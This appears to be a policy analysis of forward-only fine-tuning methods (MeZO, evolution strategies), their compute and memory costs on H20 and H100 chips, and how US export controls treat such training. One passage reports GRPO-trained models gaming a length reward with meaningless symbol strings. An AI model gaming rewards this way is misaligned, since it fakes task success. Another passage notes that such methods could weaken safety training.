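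### Forward passes, arithmetic and time

A MeZO step makes two forward passes at 2 operations per parameter and token each, for a total of 4. An Adam step takes 6, so a MeZO step needs two-thirds as much arithmetic on the same examples, but MeZO takes many more steps. Malladi and colleagues ran MeZO on the OPT models for 20,000 steps with 16 examples each, and Adam for 625 steps with 8 examples each. MeZO thus processed 320,000 examples and Adam 5,000, which means MeZO used about 43 times as much arithmetic. LoRA takes about 4 operations per parameter and token, so MeZO would use 64 times as much arithmetic as LoRA if LoRA needed as many steps as full fine-tuning.

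Malladi and colleagues nevertheless report that MeZO took half as many GPU-hours as Adam on OPT-30B. The GPU-hours are calculated from their measured times per step and the step counts above. The table includes this figure with the other ratios.

| Comparison | Ratio | Does it compare like with like? |
|---|---|---|
| MeZO to Adam, steps | 32 | No. MeZO's steps have twice as many examples and no backward pass. |
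| MeZO to Adam, arithmetic | about 43 | Yes, although Adam's models are more accurate on average. |
| MeZO to Adam, GPU-hours, OPT-2.7B | 34 | Yes. Each method ran on one A100. |
| MeZO to Adam, GPU-hours, OPT-13B | 1.6 | No. Adam ran on four A100s, very inefficiently. |
| MeZO to Adam, GPU-hours, OPT-30B | 0.5 | No. Adam ran on eight A100s, even less efficiently. |
| FZOO to MeZO, forward passes | about 1/3 | Yes. |
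| ES to reinforcement learning, training samples for equal accuracy | below 1/5 in most cases | Doubtful, because the reinforcement-learning runs may have been weak. |

The 30-billion-parameter result reflects the inefficiency of the backpropagation software more than the merits of MeZO. Each Adam step took 45.6 seconds on eight A100s to process 8 examples of about 400 tokens. Adam therefore used roughly half a per cent of the chips' peak 16-bit arithmetic, while MeZO used about 40% on its single chip. If Adam had reached 5%, it would have needed about 6 GPU-hours, compared with MeZO's 33. Malladi and colleagues say that MeZO's advantage in time depends on the implementation. That advantage could still matter to a buyer whose chips have slow links, which make it hard to run backpropagation efficiently across several chips.

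FZOO reduces the extra arithmetic of forward-only fine-tuning but does not eliminate it. With eight directions, a step takes nine forward passes, as much arithmetic as three Adam steps on the same examples. On OPT-1.3B, Dang and colleagues measured 1.66 seconds for an FZOO step, 0.72 for MeZO and 0.58 for Adam. They put Adam's usual overall speedup over MeZO at 20 times. FZOO matched that on RoBERTa-large but was only 8 to 10 times as fast as MeZO on three models of 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. By these figures, Adam is still about twice as fast as FZOO on the larger models. Dang and colleagues also count a backward pass as three forward passes. Under the usual convention of two, Adam's lead would be a third larger.

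MeZO needs many times the arithmetic of backpropagation, but the total can still be small when the fine-tuning job is small. At 400 tokens per example, the MeZO run on OPT-13B takes 6.7 × 10¹⁸ operations, which an H100 at peak speed would finish in under two hours. The extra arithmetic becomes a serious obstacle with millions of training examples, or on a chip with much slower arithmetic.

ES compares more favourably with reinforcement learning, because GRPO also has to generate answers. GRPO uses 2 operations per parameter to generate each token and at least 6 more to train on it, while ES uses only the 2 for generation. Abdi and colleagues gave both methods the same batch size and number of rollouts, and ES reached its best score after a similar number of updates to GRPO on every task except Countdown. On those tasks, ES would have needed about a quarter of GRPO's arithmetic. The saving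 in time is probably much smaller, because the speed of text generation depends mainly on memory bandwidth, and ES also has to alter and restore the weights for every version of the model.

Sarkar and colleagues report that EGGROLL reaches up to 91% of the speed at which the same hardware generates text without training, so this overhead can be small. They also report a hundredfold speed-up, but that is over a simple version of ES at large population sizes, not over backpropagation.

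ES might also need less compute if it used smaller populations. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces some failures of small populations to the way the software rescales rewards. With only two versions of the model, the rescaled scores are always 1 and −1, so rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 produce the same update as rewards of 0 and 1. In tests on Qwen models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, turning the rescaling off kept a run with a population of two from collapsing. An iteration with two versions takes a fifteenth as many forward passes as an iteration with 30, but the update is noisier, so the saving over a whole run will be less than fifteenfold.

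### Which changes to a model the evidence covers

The experiments cover some kinds of modification much better than others.

| Change to the model | Largest model tested | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting to a narrow task with known answers | 66 billion parameters | Strong. Many tasks and several model families, usually somewhat below Adam. |
| Improving reasoning on problems with checkable answers | 8 billion | Good. Several groups found large gains but disagree on whether ES beats GRPO. |
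| Changing style | 7 billion | Limited. One experiment on shorter answers. |
| Changing refusals | None | No direct test in these studies. |
| Adding knowledge | 4 billion | Weak. One gain on chemistry questions, with another likely explanation. |
| Continued pretraining | None | Indirect. Some pretraining of a different type of model. |

The largest model with an accuracy result is OPT-66B, which was tuned with both MeZO and FZOO. For evolution strategies, the largest is Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. ZO2's 175-billion-parameter result covers only memory and speed. Many open-weight models are far larger than 66 billion parameters, and the evidence for low effective rank gives reason to expect that the methods will work on them too, but doesn't show that they do.

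In the experiment on style, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for matching the length of the shortest correct answer, such as "Red" when the prompt asks for a primary colour. ES earned about the same reward as the best GRPO setting (0.92 against 0.91) but changed the model's output probabilities about half as much. With little or no penalty for such changes, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, which earned the reward without answering the question. Models trained with ES did not do this in any of the four runs.

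Like style, refusal is a tendency in how a model responds, and ES needs only a score for each response. Forward-only methods can therefore plausibly weaken safety training, as fine-tuning by backpropagation can. Training on an unrelated task might also weaken it by accident, through forgetting. Both are inferences from experiments that measured other things.

The chemistry result is the best candidate for added knowledge, but even there the model probably got better at using what it already knew. Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 200 chemistry questions, and its accuracy on 2,000 others rose from 63.4% to 76.5%. Two hundred questions can hardly contain the facts needed for 2,000 different ones. Also, when they trained the model on four tasks in sequence, its chemistry accuracy had already risen to about 69% after training only on Countdown and mathematics, before it saw any chemistry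 questions.

There is also a hard limit on how much a forward-only run can teach, because everything a model tuned with MeZO learns from its training data has to fit in the small record needed to rebuild it. For 20,000 steps at 2 bytes each, that record is 40 kilobytes, about 7,000 words of plain text, however much text the run processed. Sorting film reviews needs far less, but a new field or language would need far more. The limit grows only in proportion to the number of steps, so a megabyte would take at least 500,000 steps. An ES run with 300 iterations and a population of 30 has an even lower limit, because it produces only 9,000 rewards. Backpropagation has no comparable limit, because each step computes a separate gradient for every weight.

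That limit makes continued pretraining, in which a developer trains a finished model on a large new body of text, the least promising use. The nearest result is from Sarkar and colleagues, who used EGGROLL to pretrain recurrent language models, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time. Their models used only integer arithmetic, and training was stable. This shows that forward-only training can start without a pretrained model, but not that it can come close to backpropagation in quality or in the amount of arithmetic it needs. Dang and colleagues mention memory-efficient pretraining only as future work.

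## What an H20 can train, with and without backward passes

MeZO takes about as much memory as inference, but in the OPT-13B experiments it used 43 times the arithmetic of ordinary fine-tuning with Adam. It suits the H20 poorly because the chip has ample memory and fast links but slow arithmetic. Evolution strategies fit the H20 better because they involve generating answers, which depends more on memory bandwidth.

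### One fine-tuning job, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to adapt an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 examples of 300 tokens each. Jobs of roughly this size can be useful. *EvoOpt-LLM* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA and 3,000 examples to teach a 7-billion-parameter Huawei model to write optimisation programs for factory planning, and found clear gains with fewer than 1,500 examples. After training, 66% of the model's programs ran, but only 26% represented the problem correctly.

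The step counts and batch sizes are the ones Malladi and colleagues used for OPT-13B. The times assume that both methods run at 59 trillion 16-bit operations per second on an H20 and 396 trillion on an H100, which is 40% of each chip's peak.

| | Backpropagation | MeZO |
|---|---|---|
| Examples processed | 5 × 1,000 = 5,000 | 20,000 × 16 = 320,000 |
| Tokens processed | 1.5 million | 96 million |
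| Operations per parameter and token | 6 | 4 |
| Total operations | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 3.07 × 10¹⁸ |
| Time on one H20 | 20 minutes | 14.4 hours |
| Time on one H100 | 3 minutes | 2.2 hours |

The H100 is 6.7 times as fast as the H20 with either method, but using MeZO instead of backpropagation adds about two hours on an H100 and about fourteen on an H20.

These times are calculated, and the least certain assumption is that the chip reaches 40% of its peak. When Malladi and colleagues timed a 2.7-billion-parameter model on one A100, Adam reached roughly 13% of the chip's peak and MeZO 16%. At 13%, backpropagation on the H20 would take about an hour. MeZO would still take 14 times as long, even at 40%.

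Rewriting the weights adds little to MeZO's running time. Four rewrites of 16 GB take an H20 at least 32 milliseconds per step, or about 11 minutes over the whole run, while the two forward passes take 2.6 seconds per step. The number of steps matters more. Malladi and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning had mostly converged after five passes through the data, while MeZO could still improve after 20,000 steps. FZOO needs about a third as many forward passes as MeZO, which would cut the run to around five hours. Using 8-bit arithmetic could halve that, though ordinary training can also do many of its matrix products in 8 bits.

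### Memory at 8 and 70 billion parameters

The 20-minute figure covers only arithmetic. Full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model with Adam does not fit on one H20, because the weights and training state need 128 GB at 16 bytes per parameter and the chip has 96 GB. A developer with a single H20 would use LoRA instead. The table gives the minimum memory for each method, excluding activations, and the number of H20s needed to hold it. It assumes 16-bit weights and LoRA matrices with 0.5% as many parameters as the model.

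| Method | 8 billion parameters | H20s | 70 billion parameters | H20s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning with Adam | 128 GB | 2 | 1,120 GB | 12 |
| LoRA | 17 GB | 1 | 146 GB | 2 |
| Forward-only | 16 GB | 1 | 140 GB | 2 |

LoRA must also store activations for the backward pass. A typical 8-billion-parameter model has 32 layers and passes 4,096 numbers per token from one layer to the next. With checkpointing, the chip can store only those numbers and recompute the rest. Storing them takes about 0.6 GB for a batch of 2,400 tokens, plus working space for one layer at a time. Recomputing the rest raises LoRA's arithmetic from 4 to 6 operations per parameter per token, so the run takes the same 20 minutes as in the first table, this time on a single H20.

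Measurements without checkpointing also leave spare memory on an H20 for every method here except full fine-tuning. OPT-6.7B, the closest model that Malladi and colleagues profiled, took 14 GB for inference or MeZO, 46 GB for prefix tuning, and 156 GB for full fine-tuning. Prefix tuning needs about as much memory as LoRA.

If the developer wants to train all the weights, two H20s can split the training state between them. With ZeRO, each chip would send about 24 GB per step, which takes 0.05 seconds over the H20's links, compared with about one second for the arithmetic. So the H20's links, which were carried over from the H100, remove most of the communication problem that forward-only methods solve.

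The same pattern holds for the 70-billion-parameter model. Two H20s have enough memory to fine-tune it with either LoRA or MeZO. If both chips stay busy and the settings stay the same, LoRA with checkpointing takes 1.5 hours and MeZO takes 63. Full fine-tuning would need at least 12 chips, so MeZO needs far less hardware than that. But the main reason to prefer full fine-tuning over LoRA is that it can make larger changes to a model, and a 20,000-step MeZO run can take in only about 40 kilobytes of information from its training data.

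Malladi and colleagues argue that MeZO is more efficient than checkpointed backpropagation when both use the same amount of memory. They compare the computation needed for one gradient estimate, but MeZO's estimates are so noisy that it needs many more of them. For an H20 owner with known answers to train on, LoRA is the better choice at both model sizes.

### Evolution strategies on an H20

Forward-only training suits an H20 best when the developer can score answers but has no correct ones to imitate. Evolution strategies (ES) then spend most of their time generating text, which the H20's faster memory helps with.

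Suppose ES tunes the same 8-billion-parameter model for 300 iterations with a population of 30, and each altered version answers 32 questions with 500 tokens per answer. Each forward pass generates one token for all 32 answers and has to read 16 GB of weights. At peak bandwidth, that takes 4.0 milliseconds on an H20 and 4.8 on an H100. The run needs 300 × 30 × 500 = 4.5 million passes, which take 5 hours on the H20 and 6 on the H100, leaving out the key-value cache. The H20 is both cheaper and faster here, and 5 hours is practical for a single developer.

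This advantage depends on small batches. At about 37 answers per version, arithmetic speed starts to limit the H20. With 200 questions per version, a pass takes 21.6 milliseconds on the H20 and still 4.8 on the H100, so the run takes 27 hours on the H20 and 6 on the H100.

Long answers help the H20 again. In a model like Llama 3 8B, the key-value cache takes about 0.13 MB per token, so the cache for 200 answers of 2,000 tokens fills 52 GB. The chip has to read all of it, along with the weights, for every new token. Each pass then takes about 20 milliseconds on the H100 and about 22 on the H20. The fine-tuning that suits the H20 best is therefore ES on reasoning problems, where models write long answers.

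Better software could take away much of this advantage. With EGGROLL or the vLLM approach to zeroth-order tuning, the altered versions share one copy of the weights, so the chip can process all 30 in one batch. In the example with 32 questions per version, that batch has 960 answers. Batching cuts the time to generate one token for each answer from 143 milliseconds to about 16 on an H100, but only from 120 to 104 on an H20. If we leave out the cache and the small matrices that distinguish the versions, the whole run would take the H100 about 40 minutes and the H20 more than four hours.

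### Reinforcement learning with H20s and H800s

Two Chinese research teams have designed reinforcement-learning systems around the different strengths of the two chips. Both systems update the weights by backpropagation. One of them, *StreamRL* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), runs generation and weight updates on separate hardware. The two groups of chips can be in different data centres because they exchange only finished answers and new weights. The paper puts the cost of an H20 at about 35% of an H800's, and reports that using different chips in separate data centres improved cost-effectiveness by up to a third.

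*RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared how quickly six H20s and two H800s, which cost about the same in total, generated rollouts with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. On mathematics problems with few turns and long answers, the H20s took between 49% and 79% of the H800s' time. On FrozenLake, a game with many turns in which the model repeatedly processes a growing history, the H800s took as little as 53% of the H20s' time.

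The mathematics result favours the H20 on cost but not on speed per chip. If three H20s do between 1.3 and 2 times the work of one H800, each H20 does 42% to 68% as much. The H800 has the same memory bandwidth as the H100, which is less than the H20's, yet the H20 was slower even on a task that should have suited it. Rollouts all come from the same weights, so the chip can use larger batches, which favours strong arithmetic. ES with fully separate versions of the model doesn't share weights in this way, so it might suit the H20 better than these results suggest.

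Gao and colleagues also compared three groups of rollout chips that cost roughly the same: 208 H20s, 72 H800s, and a mix of 64 H800s and 24 H20s. In each case, 32 H800s updated the weights. The mix completed training steps 1.30 to 1.68 times as fast as the H20s alone, which were the slowest, and 1.12 to 1.37 times as fast as the H800s alone. Many of the tasks involved reading long histories, so the H20 was most useful as a supplement to the H800.

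Slow connections between the GPUs that generated answers and those that updated weights caused little delay. After each step, the system sent 61 GB of new weights for a 32-billion-parameter model over 200-gigabit Ethernet. This would have paused generation for 157 seconds, but Gao and colleagues overlapped most of the transfer with other work and cut the delay to under 10 seconds. In a week-long production run on more than 3,000 GPUs, they used one GPU for weight updates for every five that generated answers. If a developer used H20s for all the generation, only a sixth of the GPUs in such a run would need to be restricted chips.

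A developer with only H20s could run the updates on them too. A batch of 512 answers of 2,000 tokens each contains about a million tokens. At 6 operations per parameter per token, eight H20s running at 40% utilisation could update the 8-billion-parameter model in under two minutes. ES would avoid that work, but a developer doesn't need ES to do this kind of training without an H800.

### Pretraining on weaker and domestic chips

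Developers have also used backpropagation to pretrain large models on chips weaker than the H100, or on chips made in China. Tencent allegedly trained Hunyuan-Large on H20s. In 2025, Ant Group reportedly used lower-specification chips to train Ling-Plus, a mixture-of-experts model with about 290 billion parameters, and estimated that doing so cut the cost by about a fifth. Huawei says it pretrained Pangu Ultra, a 135-billion-parameter model, on about 8,000 of its Ascend chips, also in 2025.

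Such cases still seem to be exceptions. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) offers a best guess that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pretraining, except with small models. It also makes an exception for the post-training of large models, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. In one posting, the Chinese developer Z.ai says it trained GLM-Image, a 16-billion-parameter image generator, entirely on domestic chips. If Epoch AI is right about post-training, Chinese developers already modify large models by ordinary methods on hardware that US controls on finished chips do not cover.

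Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no public information on which chips were used to train more than 40% of the models it analysed. Among developers that disclose their hardware, Nvidia dominates in both the United States and China, although Chinese developers increasingly also use Ascend chips.

### Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models

Evidence from November 2026 suggests that several leading Chinese developers prefer restricted chips for pretraining when they can get them. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue reports traces of Blackwell chips in six open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group.

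Before pretraining, software fills a model's weights with random numbers generated from a seed. A GPU divides this work among its processor cores, so the number of cores affects which weight gets which number. Some weights barely change during training and keep a trace of their initial values. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for ones that reproduced these traces. B200 and B300 chips have 148 cores, while GB200 and GB300 chips have 152, so the method can distinguish the first pair from the second, and both pairs from older chips.

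The match itself looks solid. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. In a search of that size, chance alone should produce a match of about 8 standard deviations, but the strongest matches for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385. DePue also tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on physical chips. A B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of weights, 445 of them exactly, while an H100 could not, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026), a Vietnamese news report.

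It is less certain that a model was trained on the machine that created its initial weights, because a developer could create them on one machine and train them on another, though there is usually little reason to. Soha reported that unnamed senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had verified the results, but that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical GPUs.

The traces don't show where the chips were or how the companies got access to them. As far as reporters could tell at the time, Chinese companies could legally rent Blackwell chips abroad (The Vanguard USA, *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, 2026). Four days after the study came out, BIS issued an interim rule against such remote access. Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China", The Indian Express reported.

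The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu (now Z.ai), Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun carried traces of Hopper chips rather than Blackwell. His method cannot distinguish between the H800, H100 and H200, which all have 132 cores, but the H20 is commonly reported to have 78. A Hopper trace therefore probably comes from a chip with full arithmetic speed. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 on specialised non-Nvidia chips, and DePue found no Nvidia trace in it.

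Unemployment Labs estimates that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell GPUs for two to three months, within a possible range of 1,000 to 8,000 GPUs. A B200 has about 15 times the H20's TPP, so the same run would have taken 30,000 to 46,000 H20s. The largest Chinese companies could afford that many. They reportedly ordered $16 billion of H20s early in 2025, which would cover 46,000 chips even at $300,000 each, far above any plausible price. But a developer would have to house all the chips and keep them working together for months. Ant Group became known in 2025 for avoiding premium chips, yet its Ling-3.1-flash of October 2026 is among the six.

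This evidence supports the claim that weak chips limit the pretraining of frontier models. It has almost no bearing on modification, because fine-tuning starts from existing weights and leaves their original traces in place. For example, Moonshot AI built Kimi K2.7-Code, one of the models in the study, on weights with Hopper traces, and only a small part of the model, presumably added later, matches Blackwell. If someone downloaded Kimi K3 and fine-tuned it on H20s, by any method, the resulting model would still carry Blackwell traces.

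### Hardware on which forward-only methods matter

Forward-only methods help most when ordinary fine-tuning is limited by something other than arithmetic speed, such as missing support for backward passes, integer-only arithmetic, too little memory or a slow connection.

Some accelerators come with software that runs only forward passes. Their circuits could usually run backward passes too, because a backward pass consists mostly of the same matrix products as a forward pass. But the software may not let the buyer store activations or send errors back through the layers, and the buyer may be unable to program the chip directly. MeZO needs only forward passes, so it can work on these chips as long as the owner can change the weights between passes. If the manufacturer has fixed the weights in a compiled program, the owner still needs a way to load new weights or attach adapters.

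Forward-only training makes a bigger difference on integer-only chips. Backpropagation is difficult with 8-bit integers because gradients vary widely in size. A forward-only method needs only the loss or the reward, and QuZO and EGGROLL show that such training can work with low-precision or integer arithmetic. An integer-only chip with 300 trillion 8-bit operations per second, running at 40% of its peak, would finish the MeZO job in about 7 hours.

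When memory is small, the advantage of forward-only methods depends on how well the developer uses backpropagation. Malladi and colleagues measured the memory that RoBERTa-large, a 350-million-parameter model, needed beyond its weights for a batch of 16 texts. Inference and MeZO each needed 0.33 GB, while backpropagation needed 24 GB, as much as many consumer graphics cards have. But processing the texts one at a time and adding up the gradients would cut the 24 GB to about 1.5 GB, and checkpointing would reduce it further. Storing frozen weights in 4 bits lets LoRA tune an 8-billion-parameter model with about 4 GB of weights. Forward-only methods therefore matter mainly when the weights alone nearly fill the memory or when the texts are very long.

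Slow connections favour forward-only methods less than the size of the messages suggests. Suppose two sites with two H20s each share the 8-billion-parameter job over a 100-megabit internet line with a delay of 0.1 seconds per exchange:

- Full fine-tuning has to send 16 GB of gradients from each site at every step. The transfers alone take more than nine days.
- LoRA sends 80 MB per step. The transfers take 67 minutes and the arithmetic 5.
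- MeZO sends a few bytes, but it does so 20,000 times. The delays add up to 33 minutes and the arithmetic takes 3.6 hours.

LoRA finishes first, in a little over an hour. MeZO would be faster only on a connection slower than about 27 megabits per second. MeZO has a clearer advantage when the developer wants to change every weight.

The next table shows how 3A090 treats each type of hardware.

| Hardware | Treatment under 3A090 |
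|---|---|
| Accelerators without backward-pass support | The same limits as for other chips. The TPP formula counts arithmetic speed, whether or not the software supports training. |
| Integer-only chips | The same limits. 300 trillion 8-bit operations per second give a TPP of 2,400, whatever the type of number. |
| Chips with small memories | No separate limit. Most are outside the entry unless their arithmetic is fast or dense enough. |
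| Poorly connected machines | No limit on their links. The rule scores each chip separately. |

The rule therefore covers such hardware only when its arithmetic is fast, but forward-only methods can complete small jobs with slow arithmetic. A laptop accelerator rated at 45 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 360, less than a quarter of the lowest figure in 3A090. Running at 40% of its peak speed, and with enough memory for the 8 GB of weights, it could finish the MeZO job in about two days. To cover it, BIS would have to set the limit so low that ordinary laptops would need an export licence.

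## Rules that restrict training as a use

Even a laptop accelerator can finish a small forward-only fine-tuning job, so no practical limit on chip performance will stop all such jobs. A government can instead restrict training as an activity, on any chip. BIS tried this in three documents between January 2025 and January 2026, and none of them defines training as requiring a backward pass. Technical methods for distinguishing training from inference work less well on forward-only fine-tuning, because some of them look for traces that only ordinary training leaves.

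### The May 2025 guidance

US export rules include "catch-all" controls, which can require a licence for almost any item if the exporter knows it will serve a prohibited purpose, such as developing weapons of mass destruction. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains when these controls can apply to training AI models for companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. It covers three activities:

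- exporting advanced chips to a company, such as a cloud provider, that will use them for this training;
- transferring chips that are already abroad to someone who will use them for it;
- supporting the training as a US person.

A licence requirement arises only if the exporter, transferor or US person also has "knowledge" that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Under the export rules, knowledge includes awareness that such use is highly probable, and BIS warns companies not to "self-blind" by avoiding inconvenient facts. BIS may also add foreign companies that train such models to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, even if they have broken no rule.

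According to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, supplying chips to train a model for a Chinese company is a red flag that obliges the exporter to find out more about the model's purpose before going ahead, but it is not a violation in itself.

The rules probably focus on chip exports and American support because BIS thought its authority was limited. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that the export rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. A November 2026 rule now restricts large-scale remote access directly.

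BIS defines training in a footnote as feeding "large quantities of data" into a model while using "optimization algorithms" to evaluate its outputs and improve its performance. The definition does not refer to gradients or backward passes, and forward-only fine-tuning fits most of it. MeZO is an optimization algorithm that evaluates the model's predictions by their loss and changes the weights to reduce it. Evolution strategies fit even better because they usually score whole answers.

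BIS does not specify how much data counts as a large quantity or explain whether repeated readings count. The earlier job with an 8-billion-parameter model uses only 300,000 tokens of training text, but MeZO rereads them until it has processed 96 million. If a job this small falls outside the definition with MeZO, it does so at least as easily with LoRA, so the uncertainty comes from the size of the job rather than the method.

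BIS had used the same definition four months earlier in its framework on AI diffusion, where it counted fine-tuning as training. This suggests that fine-tuning also counts as training under the May statement, although BIS did not repeat the point there.

The classification matters because all three activities in the BIS statement concern training. The statement does not mention inference, although *AI diffusion rule rescinded*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes an alert about "the training and inference of Chinese AI models". The three activities therefore do not cover an exporter whose customer will only run a Chinese company's finished model. Forward-only fine-tuning makes it harder for the exporter to judge whether the customer will only run the model, because a data centre equipped only for inference can also fine-tune it this way.

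BIS's advice on checking customers is aimed at much larger operations than the MeZO job in the example, which needs one chip. According to *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, companion guidance asks exporters to look more closely at data centres that can supply 10 megawatts or more to servers with advanced chips. At about 1.3 kilowatts per H100, including its share of the server, 10 megawatts can power more than 7,000 chips.

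### The January 2026 conditions

The January 2026 rule on the H200 sets conditions that apply after delivery. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires applicants to state that the receiving facility will "manage and limit" the computing services it offers customers, "including AI model training and inference". Because BIS names both, this condition applies whether forward-only fine-tuning counts as training or inference. It is meant to keep unauthorised customers off the chips, whatever they want to compute.

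The binding text doesn't repeat the phrase about training and inference. It requires a description of how the recipient checks its customers and a list of intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places. Neither requirement depends on the type of work the chips are used for.

Another condition, which applies to recipients that rent out computing power, does depend on training. These recipients may not transfer "model weights trained on the AI commodities" to users that the licence application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees. Inference leaves the weights unchanged, so it produces no new weights for this condition to cover. Forward-only fine-tuning does produce new weights, and in ordinary language they have been trained on those chips.

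BIS does not define "trained" in the rule, so it is unclear whether the condition covers a model that a developer pretrained elsewhere and only fine-tuned on an H200. A narrow reading covers only models pretrained on the licensed chips, while a broad reading covers any model whose weights were changed on them. The broad reading fits the condition's purpose better, because it keeps undisclosed users from receiving what the chips produced. The same question arises whether the developer fine-tunes with LoRA or MeZO.

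One uncertainty specific to forward-only methods is whether "model weights" includes the small record from which anyone with the original model can rebuild a MeZO-tuned one. BIS could settle this by defining weights to include any data from which a recipient can reconstruct them.

### The control on model weights

A year earlier, BIS had tried to control trained models themselves in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A new entry on the control list, ECCN 4E091, covered the unpublished weights of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. BIS used the number of operations as a proxy for capability and wrote that it would consider better measures as they became available.

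The count included pretraining and "any subsequent training, such as fine-tuning". BIS used the usual formula of 2 operations per weight for a forward pass and 4 for a backward pass. Developers had to count every step of training, regardless of the implementation, so a method without a backward pass would still have counted. MeZO takes so many more steps that a whole run would have added far more operations to the count than a run with backpropagation.

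The control exempted open-weight models. It also exempted models derived from them, unless the additional training exceeded both 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and 25% of the operations needed to train a model as capable as the best open-weight model at the time. The preamble gives the fixed limit as 2 × 10²⁵, but exporters have to follow the regulatory text. The next table applies these limits to the earlier examples.

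| Run | Counted operations | Runs needed to reach 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, 8 billion parameters | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 350 million |
| Evolution strategies, 8 billion parameters, 32 questions per version | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 11 million |
| MeZO, 8 billion parameters | 3.1 × 10¹⁸ | 8 million |
| MeZO, 70 billion parameters | 2.7 × 10¹⁹ | 930,000 |

An H20 running at 40% of its peak would need about 13,000 years to use up the allowance. The rule would have counted forward-only fine-tuning as training but still permitted it, along with nearly all other fine-tuning of open-weight models.

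BIS intended this result. It wrote that users of open-weight models may need to fine-tune them for beneficial purposes, and that the benefits of publishing such models outweighed the risks for the time being. It also recognised that anyone with a model's weights can more easily remove safeguards against dangerous uses. It chose to keep the weights of the most capable closed models from people who might do this, rather than limit how much people could modify weights they already had.

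Fine-tuning a closed model already above the threshold could only add to its count of training operations. The control on foreign-made models also covered models modified through "fine-tuning, quantization, or other techniques", according to the unofficial text of *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies. BIS explained in the preamble that further training on chips outside 3A090 would not release a controlled model from the restrictions. If an H20 owner had fine-tuned such a model, with or without a backward pass, it would have remained controlled.

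The framework treated training and inference differently in data centres with special permission to import large numbers of chips. In most countries these data centres could not train a model above the 10²⁶ threshold without BIS's agreement. They could fine-tune one using up to 25% of the operations in its original training, and they were free to rent out chips for inference. A forward-only run on a rented inference server would have counted as fine-tuning under BIS's definition. But the limit for even the smallest model above the threshold was 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, so this would not have affected runs like those in the table in practice.

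BIS also anticipated that developers might do part of training through inference. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data from another model, the developer also had to count the operations that generated the data. A rule that counted only the updates would have missed most of the computation in some kinds of training. Evolution strategies are an extreme case, because nearly all their computation is inference.

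BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it would not enforce the framework. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 rescinded the framework and removed ECCN 4E091, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS wrote in that rule that the framework "has never been enforced", as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports. The framework was the only one of the three documents with a method for measuring how much training had taken place.

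### Fixed sets of chips and slow links

A restriction on use is hard to enforce once the chip is abroad. CNAS (2024) notes that exporters and the Commerce Department cannot reliably tell who has AI chips after export, which is why the controls apply regardless of the user or purpose. Several groups have therefore proposed building the restriction into the hardware.

One approach follows from BIS's 2023 question about chips that cannot join large clusters. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests preventing unauthorised model training by selling chips in fixed sets, with fast connections within each set but only slow ones to chips outside it. Gabriel Kulp, Daniel Gonzales and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, have also worked on technical solutions that would exempt restricted chips from 3A090, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled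 Governance Mechanisms*.

These proposals assume that dangerous training needs many chips that exchange large amounts of data. The original 2022 limits rested on a similar idea. *Where the Chips Fall*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes it as the view that AI capability came from powerful chips and the ability to connect large numbers of them.

The assumption is sound for pretraining a frontier model by backpropagation, but fine-tuning often fits inside a single set. A set of 256 H20s would have 24.6 terabytes of memory. The full training state of a trillion-parameter model takes 16 terabytes, so a developer could fine-tune all its weights by backpropagation without using the slow outside link.

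Forward-only methods matter more for small sets of chips. Eight H20s have 768 GB of memory, which can hold the full training state of a model with 48 billion parameters or only the weights of one with 384 billion. MeZO could therefore tune a much larger model on those chips than full backpropagation could. LoRA comes close to MeZO, with room for about 370 billion parameters before counting activations.

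A linking limit that allowed only smaller sets would not stop people from fine-tuning a model with forward passes unless it also stopped inference on that model. MeZO needs little more memory or interconnect than inference, so a set too small for MeZO would also be too small to serve the model.

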